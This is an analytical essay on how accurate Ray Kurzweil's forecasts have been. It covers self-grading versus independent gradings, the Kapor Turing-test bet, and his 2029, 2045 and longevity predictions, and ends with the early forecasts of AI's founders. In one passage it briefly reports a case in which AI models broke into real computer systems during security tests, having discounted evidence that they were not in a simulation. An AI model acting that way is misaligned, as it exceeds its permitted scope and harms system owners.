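| Luu, 2022 | 59 about dates from 1985 to 2019 | Luu | 7% | left out | 93% |

### Where the 86 percent comes from

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year. He considered 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three partially correct, two about ten years off, and one wrong, though he said that one was tongue in cheek.

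In the October report, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. His score was eight points lower than before, although he was again grading his own predictions for the same year from the same book.

The 86 percent figure (127 of 147) has since become part of Kurzweil's reputation. Luu traces much of its spread to an article by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis described the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", although they all come from one book and concern one year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) repeats the figure but adds that some independent estimates are much lower. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil's AI vision unfolds* calls all 147 predictions "quantifiable", but only one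 of the first seventeen in Kurzweil's report sets a numerical target.

The report gives Kurzweil's reasons for each verdict, so readers can see how he arrives at such a high score. Some of the verdicts are plainly right. Laptops became much lighter, computers came with wireless internet, and people bought music as files with no physical object. Others depend on a generous reading of the prediction. He had predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he rates this correct partly because people carry iPods in their shirt pockets, also citing a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

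Kurzweil also predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He rates this partially correct because a dictation app became popular in December 2009, though he concedes that most text is not dictated. He rates as correct his claim that most people prefer to keep private information under their own physical control, and in the same passage he cites a survey in which 69 percent of online Americans used webmail, stored data online or ran software online. He says his verdicts apply to the end of 2009, but several of the "correct" ones rest partly on products from 2010, such as Apple's iPad and Microsoft's Kinect.

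### Rennie's critique and Kurzweil's reply

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, attacked the 94 percent figure in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He argued that Kurzweil's clear predictions tended to be unoriginal, and that most of the others had so many loopholes that hardly anything could refute them. Rennie did not compute his own score.

His best example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. Kurzweil could answer that he meant computing would move into phones and other small devices, but that had already happened when he spoke, since the BlackBerry and the Treo had been on sale for years. On that reading, he predicted only that popular gadgets would become more popular.

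Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil tends to attach doubtful details to safe predictions. For example, Kurzweil was right that schools would use more technology, but he added that students would work mainly by voice and stylus on computers weighing less than a pound, and that software would do the teaching while teachers looked after motivation and well-being.

Rennie is less convincing on originality. Kurzweil often gets credit for foreseeing the popular internet in 1990, and Rennie points out that the French were already booking train tickets on Minitel, a state-run network with almost three million terminals in 1987. But the newspaper article he takes this from opens by reporting that the same vision had "proved illusory" in the United States, so predicting it three years later was still risky.

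Kurzweil's objection began with the word "foolproof" and made much of it, according to an editor's note that IEEE Spectrum added in December 2010. Rennie had never used the word; an editor inserted it after he approved the text. The complaint is fair against the magazine, but it does not affect Rennie's argument.

Kurzweil's answer to his critics in general is stronger. He accuses them of selection bias, because anyone can pick seven failures out of 108 predictions. He made the same reply in 2012, when Alex Knapp of Forbes called his predictions for 2009 mostly inaccurate. *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) quotes him as calling Knapp's headline "blatantly inaccurate", since he had made 147 predictions and reported on all of them. The New Atlantis agreed with Knapp, but it singled out one spectacular miss, which is weak evidence about the other 146 predictions. Kurzweil had predicted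 that computing would have brought "continued economic expansion" by 2009, a year that began in a deep recession.

### The volunteers' verdicts

Armstrong's 2013 assessment addressed selection bias by covering the whole list of predictions. He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. Because the grades depended so much on personal judgment, he then divided the text about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum for futurology. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them returned a total of 531 verdicts. Each received the list in a different random order so that nobody could start with the most obvious errors.

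The graders marked each prediction true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Under the instructions, which are in the companion post *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Kurzweil got two extra years, until 2011, and graders could not mark a prediction down for being trivial. They also could not give him the benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous. Armstrong's test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. If nobody at the time could have known what a sentence meant, it got no credit for fitting the facts in hindsight.

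The nine volunteers graded statements true or weakly true in 42 percent of their verdicts and false or weakly false in 46 percent. Volunteers on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good works, gave 204 verdicts under nearly the same instructions, except that they could choose which statements to grade. They were harsher, with 30 percent of verdicts true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. This suggests that changing the graders alone can move the score by a dozen points, though the Youtopia graders' freedom to choose statements may account for some of the gap.

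The panel had only nine volunteers, who graded unequal numbers of statements. Olivia Schaefer graded all 172, which made up about a third of the verdicts, though weighting every volunteer equally made very little difference. The grading was not blind, and in *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, the discussion that preceded the exercise, the organizers expected volunteers to realize whose predictions they were researching. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also uses Kurzweil's predictions as one of its five case studies.

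In 2020 Armstrong used a much better panel of 34 people to grade 105 statements about 2019. Twenty-four of them graded every statement, and the panel gave 3,078 verdicts in total. He asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic. This time 12 percent of the verdicts were "true", 12 percent "weakly true", 10 percent "cannot decide", 15 percent "weakly false" and 50 percent "false".

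The graders agreed unanimously on only five statements, which they marked false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as the claim that an "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available and fully convincing. The statement with the best average grade was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second best, a more impressive prediction, was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made.

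The share of favorable verdicts fell from 42 percent for the ten-year forecasts to 24 percent for the twenty-year ones. The panels differed, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that Kurzweil is right about the long-term trend and wrong only about short-term variations. If that were so, the longer forecasts should have done better.

Luu thinks even 24 percent is too generous. He objects to pooling the verdicts, because 12 percent of verdicts being "true" does not mean that 12 percent of the predictions were true. When he averaged the verdicts for each statement and rounded to the nearest grade, only three of the 105 statements came out as "true". His count is correct, but averaging pulls grades toward the middle, since a statement comes out as "true" only if almost all its graders agree. It also reduces the share of "false" from 50 percent to 30. The averages show how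 rarely the graders agreed that Kurzweil was right, but they are no better than the pooled verdicts at measuring how often he was right.

### How Luu arrives at 7 percent

Luu graded the predictions as written. He counted a near miss as wrong, and a prediction that joined several claims with "and" as wrong unless all of them were true. He left out predictions that were too vague or that he could not check. Of the remaining 59, he judged four correct. He allows that one could add three more correct predictions, which would make the total seven of 62, or 11 percent.

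Luu graded Wikipedia's summary of Kurzweil's predictions, not Kurzweil's list of 147, because Diamandis had cited that summary in support of the 86 percent. The summary includes forecasts from the 1990 book and many for 2019, which Kurzweil's 2010 report did not cover. Its bullets are an editor's condensed versions of Kurzweil's sentences, so Luu holds Kurzweil to the exact wording of text that Kurzweil did not write. The 7 percent is good evidence that Diamandis's source does not support his claim, but it can't show how many of the 147 verdicts are wrong.

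Luu writes that the predictions that came true were mostly dull, which may matter more than the percentage. One was that the world economy would not collapse. Another was that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019, which required only that their slow, steady growth continue. A forecaster can be forgiven a low score if some of their wild predictions come true, but Luu found that Kurzweil's did not.

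### A dozen computers on the body

Kurzweil wrote that people in 2009 would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", connected by "body LANs" (local area networks). Graders reach quite different verdicts on this sentence because they use different rules.

Kurzweil calls the prediction essentially correct. He imagines a person at a desk with a phone, camera, music player or wireless headset in their pockets and a computer, printer and other devices in front of them. Many of these contain more than one processor, so his total is "close to a dozen" computers. He adds that multi-core chips would soon take the number past twelve, which means he counts each core as a computer.

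Rennie thinks the claim fails even if phones, music players and credit cards with chips all count. He questions whether anyone carries a dozen of them, and how many are networked apart from a phone and its earpiece.

Under Armstrong's instructions, a volunteer could also reasonably mark the statement false or weakly false. The rules allow no benefit of the doubt, and a reader in 1999 would hardly have taken "computers on and around their bodies" to include a printer or one core of a processor. Someone who judged the networking claim separately might call it weakly true, since many people did use wireless headsets.

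The prediction of a dozen networked computers is not in the list Luu graded, but he rejected a similar one, that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones existed. By the same standard, the dozen-computer prediction fails on both the number and the network. It arguably still fails in 2026. Somebody with a phone, a smartwatch and two wireless earbuds has four computers on their body, and a laptop nearby makes five.

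### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil's grades differ from the volunteers' mostly because of words like "common", "typical" and "routinely". Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and he stands by the prediction because manufacturers used them in most image sensors and some other devices. In the same passage he mentions a forecast that one important type of 3D chip would have 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie used a similar forecast to show that the chips were a niche product.

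Kurzweil also changes how strictly he reads his predictions. He defends his prediction about displays in eyeglasses with a literal reading, pointing out that he never said they would be common, but he uses a very loose one to count an iPod in a pocket as a computer embedded in clothing. Both readings may be defensible, but a grader who always picks the more favorable one will give almost anybody a high score. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports that he graded his own forecasts from the 1990s and found 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct, for a total of 88 percent, slightly higher than Kurzweil's score.

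Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by giving numbers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who reviews his own predictions every January, gives specific years and, for some technologies, adoption percentages.

The score also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, so the passage scored 50 percent. Wikipedia reduces the passage to one bullet about smart roads and driverless cars on highways, which scores zero.

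Related predictions also tend to fail together. Suppose a forecaster writes one sentence on each of nine topics and is right about all of them, but writes four sentences about smart roads that are all wrong because the roads don't exist. Counting topics gives a score of 9 out of 10, or 90 percent, while counting sentences gives 9 out of 13, or 69 percent. When the shared assumption is right, counting sentences raises the score instead. Many of Kurzweil's statements depend on computers getting cheaper and smaller, so his 147 predictions amount to far fewer than 147 independent tests of his foresight.

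Tolerance on dates matters less than one might expect. Kurzweil's allowance of a few years raises his score for 2009 from 78 to 86 percent, and Armstrong's volunteers still gave him 42 percent with two years of grace. The effect of Kurzweil's allowance is probably somewhat larger than his figures show, because some of his "correct" verdicts already count products from 2010. Partial credit can matter more. In Armstrong's 2020 exercise, the favorable share is 12 percent if only "true" counts and 24 percent if "weakly true" counts as well. The effect is smaller in the State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own yearly forecasts and scores 53 percent with no credit for partial hits and 59 percent with half credit.

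These percentages don't measure how much Kurzweil knew that others did not, because no grader had a baseline. Under Armstrong's rules, "Computers will get faster" counts as a true prediction, and a forecaster could reach any score by making enough predictions like it. But 50 percent would be superb for a list of unlikely events. Armstrong thinks that even 30 percent is much better than chance. When readers asked what chance would be, he said that his judgment was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish a base rate.

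Readers suggested two ways to compare Kurzweil's record with other people's. One wanted Kurzweil to publish new ten-year predictions and a group of non-experts to say which they agreed with, so that graders could later compare his accuracy with theirs. Another proposed using as a control group the predictions that a self-described remote viewer, a kind of psychic, published in 1998. This idea has some merit because that book also contains many dated statements about computers. If they scored 30 percent under the same rules, Kurzweil's 42 percent would look rather ordinary. Nobody seems to have made either comparison.

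### The defense that Kurzweil is right but early

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the future right and only the dates wrong. He makes a similar argument himself, saying that his critics claim he is off by decades or centuries, not just a few years, or that what he predicts will never happen. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029, so he loses a bet, but it passes in 2033. He asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct.

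This is a good defense of some predictions. One critic called Kurzweil's forecast of a supercomputer as powerful as the brain "wildly, laughably wrong", but IBM was already building one, and the forecast was only a few years off. An error of that size hardly matters when the alternative view is that it would never happen.

That defense is awkward, though, for Kurzweil, who took up forecasting to time his inventions. Rennie remarks that anyone who had relied on Kurzweil's dates to launch a product that depended on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

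Most of the predictions are that some technology will exist or be widespread. Such predictions tend to become true and stay true, so almost any optimistic forecaster's score will rise over time. Predictions can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's theory. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. This suddenly happened in many countries in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and then largely stopped. To defend his record, it is therefore not enough to show that predictions eventually came true. The delays should also be short and roughly similar from one prediction to the next.

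Nobody appears to have published a full regrading of the 2019 statements since 2022. The next table gives new verdicts on six of them, not taken from any published grading. The six were chosen to include both hits and misses, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate Kurzweil's overall score. Their wording follows the excerpts in *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post, and *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, along with the lists that Luu and Armstrong's volunteers graded.

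| Statement about 2019 | In 2019 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People use near-unbreakable encryption, but privacy remains a major political issue | True | True |
| People routinely use translating machines in conversation | Weakly true at best | True, at least for travelers |
| People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities | Weakly true | True |
| Most interaction with computers is through gestures and spoken conversation | False | False |
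| Displays in glasses and contact lenses are the main way to communicate and use the web | False | False |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | False | False |

Translation fits the defense best. As late as 2022, Luu called speech translation on phones comically bad, though useful to tourists. Samsung built live translation of calls into its phones in 2024, and Apple added live translation to its earbuds in 2025. Measured against 2019, Kurzweil was about five years early. But his 1990 book had predicted translating telephones for the early 2000s, and his 1999 book predicted them for 2009, about 15 years too early.

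Kurzweil expected people to start treating automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. This prediction has aged very well for every role except caretaker, which is still rare. A few people had such relationships in 2019, through apps like Replika. By 2025, nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, according to a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media.

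Kurzweil's prediction about speech and gestures is harder to judge. Computers can now hold a fluent spoken conversation, which was the difficult part, but most people still type and tap. A generous grader could count touchscreen swipes as gestures, but by that standard the prediction was arguably already true in 2019, for a reason that has little to do with conversation.

The other two predictions are far from coming true. Companies sell virtual-reality headsets and glasses with small displays, but people communicate and read the web mainly on phones and laptops. American life expectancy was 78.9 years in the blog post's 2019 check and is still about 79. Luu estimates the long-run gain at about 0.2 years per year, and at that rate it would take another century to reach 100.

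Kurzweil has also kept pushing back his dates for gains in life expectancy. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year of life expectancy every year. By 2016, Luu notes, he was giving the date as 2029, thirteen years away.

No single adjustment to Kurzweil's timing fits all of these predictions. If they were ten years early, glasses would have to replace phones by 2029 and Americans would have to gain 21 years of life expectancy in about three years. If everything took twice as long as he expected, the deadline would be 2039, which is conceivable for the glasses but would be astonishing for life expectancy.

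Around 2020, a reader of Armstrong's results pointed out a better pattern, which is that Kurzweil overestimates how fast hardware and biology will change but does much better on software. The reader noted that speech recognition and translation had improved greatly by then, and that nobody in 1999 could have predicted this just by extrapolating from the methods of the time. Events since then have strengthened the case, and give some reason to take his date for human-level AI more seriously than his overall scores would suggest. His date for the merger of people and machines deserves less trust because it also depends on biology.

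## The forecasts for 2029 and 2045 as they stand in late 2026

Kurzweil still stands by 2029 as the date for human-level AI, now three years away, but he has made the target harder. It was originally the Turing test. In a 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*), he defined AGI as AI that can do what an expert can do in every field, all at the same time, and said AI was "not quite there yet".

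Kurzweil repeated his 2029 date for AGI in January 2026 on Moonshots, the podcast of his friend Peter Diamandis. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that AI might convince people in 2027 or 2028, and that by 2029 "everyone will accept it". According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the same interview, he now considers the Turing test too weak because a machine can pass it by matching an ordinary person. A stricter test makes his forecast harder to meet, and few forecasters do that as their deadline approaches. But universal acceptance is a poor test of a forecast, since people may keep disagreeing about AGI whatever the machines can do.

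He has also kept 2045 as the date for the merger of people and machines, and now speaks of a millionfold gain in intelligence. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he called 2045 conservative. In October 2024, Diamandis asked him why the singularity should take another 16 years if machines match every human expert by 2029. Kurzweil answered that such machines would be like having more people around, and that the singularity requires people themselves to change. When asked whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion, he said it would not and that progress would be exponential.

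In January 2026 Kurzweil also said that the next ten years would bring his "definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. A thousandfold gain in ten years is consistent with a millionfold gain in twenty, since both amount to about one doubling a year, but he now uses "singularity" for two dates a decade apart. There is no scale on which one person could be a thousand times as intelligent as another, so the figures make sense only as amounts of computing.

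### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

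Turing left most details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name somebody, and these two choose a third member with a middle-ground position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know.
3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. All four candidates try to seem human and may invent their life stories.
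4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The computer has to meet both conditions. A session consists of at least three such trials, and Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money.

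The ranking condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so they rank the four candidates at random and label only the lowest one a machine. The computer then passes 56 percent of trials (9 in 16). The rules don't specify how to combine the trials of a session, and the committee's decision on this could matter more than another year of AI progress. At 56 percent per trial, the computer has a 92 percent chance of passing at least one trial in three, but only an 18 percent chance of passing all three.

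Kapor argued that a machine without a body, senses, feelings or awareness could not talk convincingly about human experience. He wrote that most human knowledge is tacit. People learn it by living and never write it down, so a machine that learned from scanned books would lack it, and a smart judge would find out. He conceded that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam.

Kurzweil relied on his hardware trend and on scientists' progress in copying the brain's methods. He also wrote that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed version of the test.

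Kapor's argument about books now looks weak. Language models learn mostly from text, and they write fluently about grief, the taste of lemons and awkward family dinners, so much supposedly tacit knowledge must be recoverable from what people write. Short tests don't settle his argument about a smart judge, because they give such a judge very little time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports the best-known short test. The judges, 284 students and paid online workers, exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions,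 56 percent of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen 36 percent of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen 23 percent of the time, which suggests that some judges were not hard to fool.

This was a real pass of a fair test, and most people in 2002 would not have expected it. It does not settle the bet, because the bet's interviews last two hours instead of five minutes. That gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, check whether a life story is consistent, and try questions known to trip up language models. The committee can also choose judges who know those questions. Kurzweil told TWiT's hosts that AI still had to get better at maintaining a consistent personality and would have to "dumb itself down", since a candidate who compares two books in 40 seconds is obviously a computer.

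He has held other claims to the same standard. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried the chatbot and was unimpressed. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. By 2025 he thought this period had begun and would last about five years.

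Forecasters favor Kurzweil, though the most recent available figures are from 2025. In October 2025, the 525 people who had answered Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a pass at 85 percent. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60 percent chance. Part of the gap may exist because the Manifold question requires the foundation to declare Kurzweil the winner.

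The 85 percent looks too high beside another Metaculus forecast from the same time. A smaller group predicting when an AI would first pass any "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test gave a median of May 2029 and a one-in-four chance that none would pass until after October 2033. The two forecasts can't both be right unless the bet's test is much easier. AI companies also have little reason to build a model that pretends to be human for two hours, so someone may have to make one for the bet. Kurzweil is still more likely to win than lose, but 60 percent seems a better estimate than 85.

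### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

Under Kurzweil's stricter definition of AGI, the best evidence for 2029 comes from mathematics and computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a decades-old assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was found with the help of AI. Few human experts have done anything comparable in their own field, let alone in several.

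AI is less reliable at ordinary professional work. The coding company Cognition grades AI-written code changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the top score in a November comparison was 49.1 percent. Judgment is another weakness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence to the contrary.

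Physical work lags further behind. In January 2026 Kurzweil was still predicting that robots would be able to clean up after a meal by 2026 or 2027. His definition of AGI makes no exception for experts who work with their hands, so surgeons and electricians presumably count, which would make 2029 a demanding date. The date is quite plausible if only work at a computer counts.

### A right date and a right mechanism

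If AI meets the definition by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve a lot of credit for the date. He says that several hundred experts met at Stanford in 2000 to discuss his prediction, and that their consensus was that it would take a hundred years. His method will deserve less credit, because it combined a hardware trend with a theory about software that was mostly wrong.

He expected the software to come from studying the brain. In the text of the bet, he wrote that scientists had already reverse-engineered two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions and would understand its principles of operation "well within thirty years". Instead, developers trained large networks of very simplified artificial neurons to predict text, using far more data and computing than anybody used in 2002, and did not need to know how the brain produces language.

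Other parts of his account are more accurate. Kurzweil argued that the brain's initial design is small, with about 23 million bytes of useful information in the genome, and that most of its complexity comes from learning. Language models fit this description rather well, since a fairly short program becomes a capable system by training on an enormous amount of text. He also expected AI to read all human literature and millions of websites, but only after it had mastered basic language, whereas the models learned language by reading.

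Kurzweil's argument for 2029 in particular depends on his expectations about brain research, because he based his allowance for software on them. A defender could say that brain scanning was only an illustration, and that the law of accelerating returns implies somebody will find a way to use computing once it is cheap enough, as somebody did. This is a reasonable defense of his general outlook, and computing clearly was necessary. But without the expectations about brain research, 2029 is a good guess about how long a different kind of research would take.

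Kurzweil's hardware claim has changed too. In the text of the bet, he still claimed double exponential growth, which curves upward on a logarithmic chart. In 2024 he told Science Friday that the price-performance of computing forms "an absolutely straight line" on such a chart, which means ordinary exponential growth. He told TWiT's hosts that it had risen 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, to about half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which works out to one doubling every year and a half.

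If the straight line on Kurzweil's current chart continues, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2080. In 2005 he used that threshold to date the singularity to 2045, so his original argument no longer supports that date.

### Machines in the brain

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain will provide the connection needed to merge people with machines. He expects that people will then be unable to tell whether an idea came from their own neurons or from a computer in the cloud. In 2002 he called it conservative to expect scanners the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years. That period ends in 2027, and no such device is close to ready.

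Present devices are much cruder. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, places electrodes in the brain through a hole in the skull, which allows paralyzed patients to control a computer by thought. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that about a dozen people had Neuralink implants by September 2026. The startup is Subsense, which Kurzweil now advises. It hopes to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and use magnetic coils in a cap to stimulate neurons or read their activity. This would avoid surgery, as Kurzweil wants, but the particles are not robots. Subsense has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice, and showed reporters a cap that did not work.

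A medical version in the late 2030s is conceivable if the mouse experiments go well. Kurzweil's forecast requires far more, including willing users and regulators and a device that carries thoughts. Current implants mainly carry commands to move a cursor or type. AI could greatly speed up the design of such a device without shortening the years doctors need to observe its effects on a living brain.

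Some philosophers doubt that the merger would be a gain even if the engineering worked. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil says that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, warns in the same article that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you". If Schneider is right, a person's brain might become a million times more powerful by 2045, as Kurzweil forecasts, but the original person might no longer exist.

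### The receding date for longer lives

Kurzweil also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. It would not make anyone immortal, since accidents would still kill people. He has made this prediction since 2001, initially with earlier dates, and gave the date of 2032 in Barcelona in March 2025. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, nevertheless presents that date as a bold new prediction, and Antipov (2026), in *Год прожит — год возвращён*, links it to a February 2026 interview in Boston Magazine.

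| Year of the statement | Predicted date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | by 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | around 2030 | 6 |
| 2025 | around 2032 | 7 |
| 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

So the predicted date is four years closer than it was 25 years ago. The claim is also narrower. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote about life expectancy in general. In the 2024 book, quoted in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026), he makes the prediction for "the most diligent and informed people", a group for which no government publishes statistics.

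Kurzweil says that diligent people already get back as much as four months for each year they live. Measured gains are smaller. S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his colleagues studied eight countries with very long-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, as reported in 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026). Outside the United States, life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or about 2.7 months a year, and in most places the gains were slowing. American life expectancy has risen by about two years since 2001.

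People "get back" some time each year even without medical progress. The US Social Security Administration's life table, which assumes that death rates stay as they are, gives a 60-year-old man another 21.79 years and a 61-year-old man another 21.04. A man who lives through that year loses only nine months of remaining life expectancy, because he was not among those who died at 60. It is unclear whether Kurzweil's four months include this effect. If they do, it would account for three of them for men of that age.

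To reach escape velocity, medicine would have to cut death rates by about 8 percent at every age, every year. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a cut of that size is like making everybody a year younger, and adds roughly a year to life expectancy. The gains that Olshansky's team measured correspond to cuts of about 2 percent a year. The team found that each further year of life expectancy takes a larger cut than the last, because the big gains of the twentieth century came from keeping children and young adults alive.

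Kurzweil answers that AI will speed up research. He expects biological simulators to test treatments "in hours rather than the years that clinical trials typically require" (quoted in Hopewell). In Barcelona he offered his own health as evidence, saying that a new drug had cut his bad cholesterol to 10 and that an external artificial pancreas managed his diabetes. Both treatments are impressive, but each deals with a single disease, and a patient who escapes heart disease still grows old and dies of something else. Drugs that clear aging cells come closer to treating aging itself, though Antipov notes that nobody has shown they make people live much longer.

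Olshansky calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". He thinks slowing biological aging is a worthwhile goal, but says that if a treatment is meant to add 20 years of life, researchers would have to wait 20 years to see whether patients get them. That objection applies to proving that one treatment works. Escape velocity in a whole population would show up in national statistics within two or three years, because death rates would be falling several times faster than before. Even other optimists expect it later than Kurzweil does. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on aging, gives about even odds of reaching it by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

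## How other forecasters of advanced AI have done

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. Few forecasters have kept a date for that long. Most have either moved theirs or seen it pass. But until human-level AI arrives, we can only identify forecasts that were too early, such as 1978, and not those that are too late, as 2100 may be.

### The founders of AI and their dates

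A handful of the field's founders made the best-known early forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. He found that the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973 and that later writers have often exaggerated it.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the earliest AI programs. In November 1957 Simon delivered their joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), at a banquet for operations researchers. He gave computers ten years to become world chess champion and to write music that critics would take seriously. The chess prediction took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year after that match, a philosopher emailed Simon to ask where he had published the prediction. In the exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the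 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, so Kurzweil is not the only forecaster to grade himself kindly. (Simon did add that some people never seem to learn.)

In his most quoted sentence, Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face service. That is a fair point about Simon's view of the job market, which has aged well, but his prediction about what machines could do was still wrong. Simon distinguished what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do, and in 1980 they could not do most human work at any price.

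I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, had already dated it twice. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Scaling it up to a baby would cost many times more, and going on to a baby Newton only a little more. People would then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He derived the cost from the number of neurons in the brain, but gave no calculation for the date, which he introduced with "For what it is worth".

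Good's fallback prediction was more accurate than his forecast. He wrote that if machine intelligence hit a ceiling, computers would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. This describes the language models of the early 2020s fairly well. In 1965 Good gave no date more specific than the end of the century. By 1970 his guess was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 15 years later than his central date from 11 years before.

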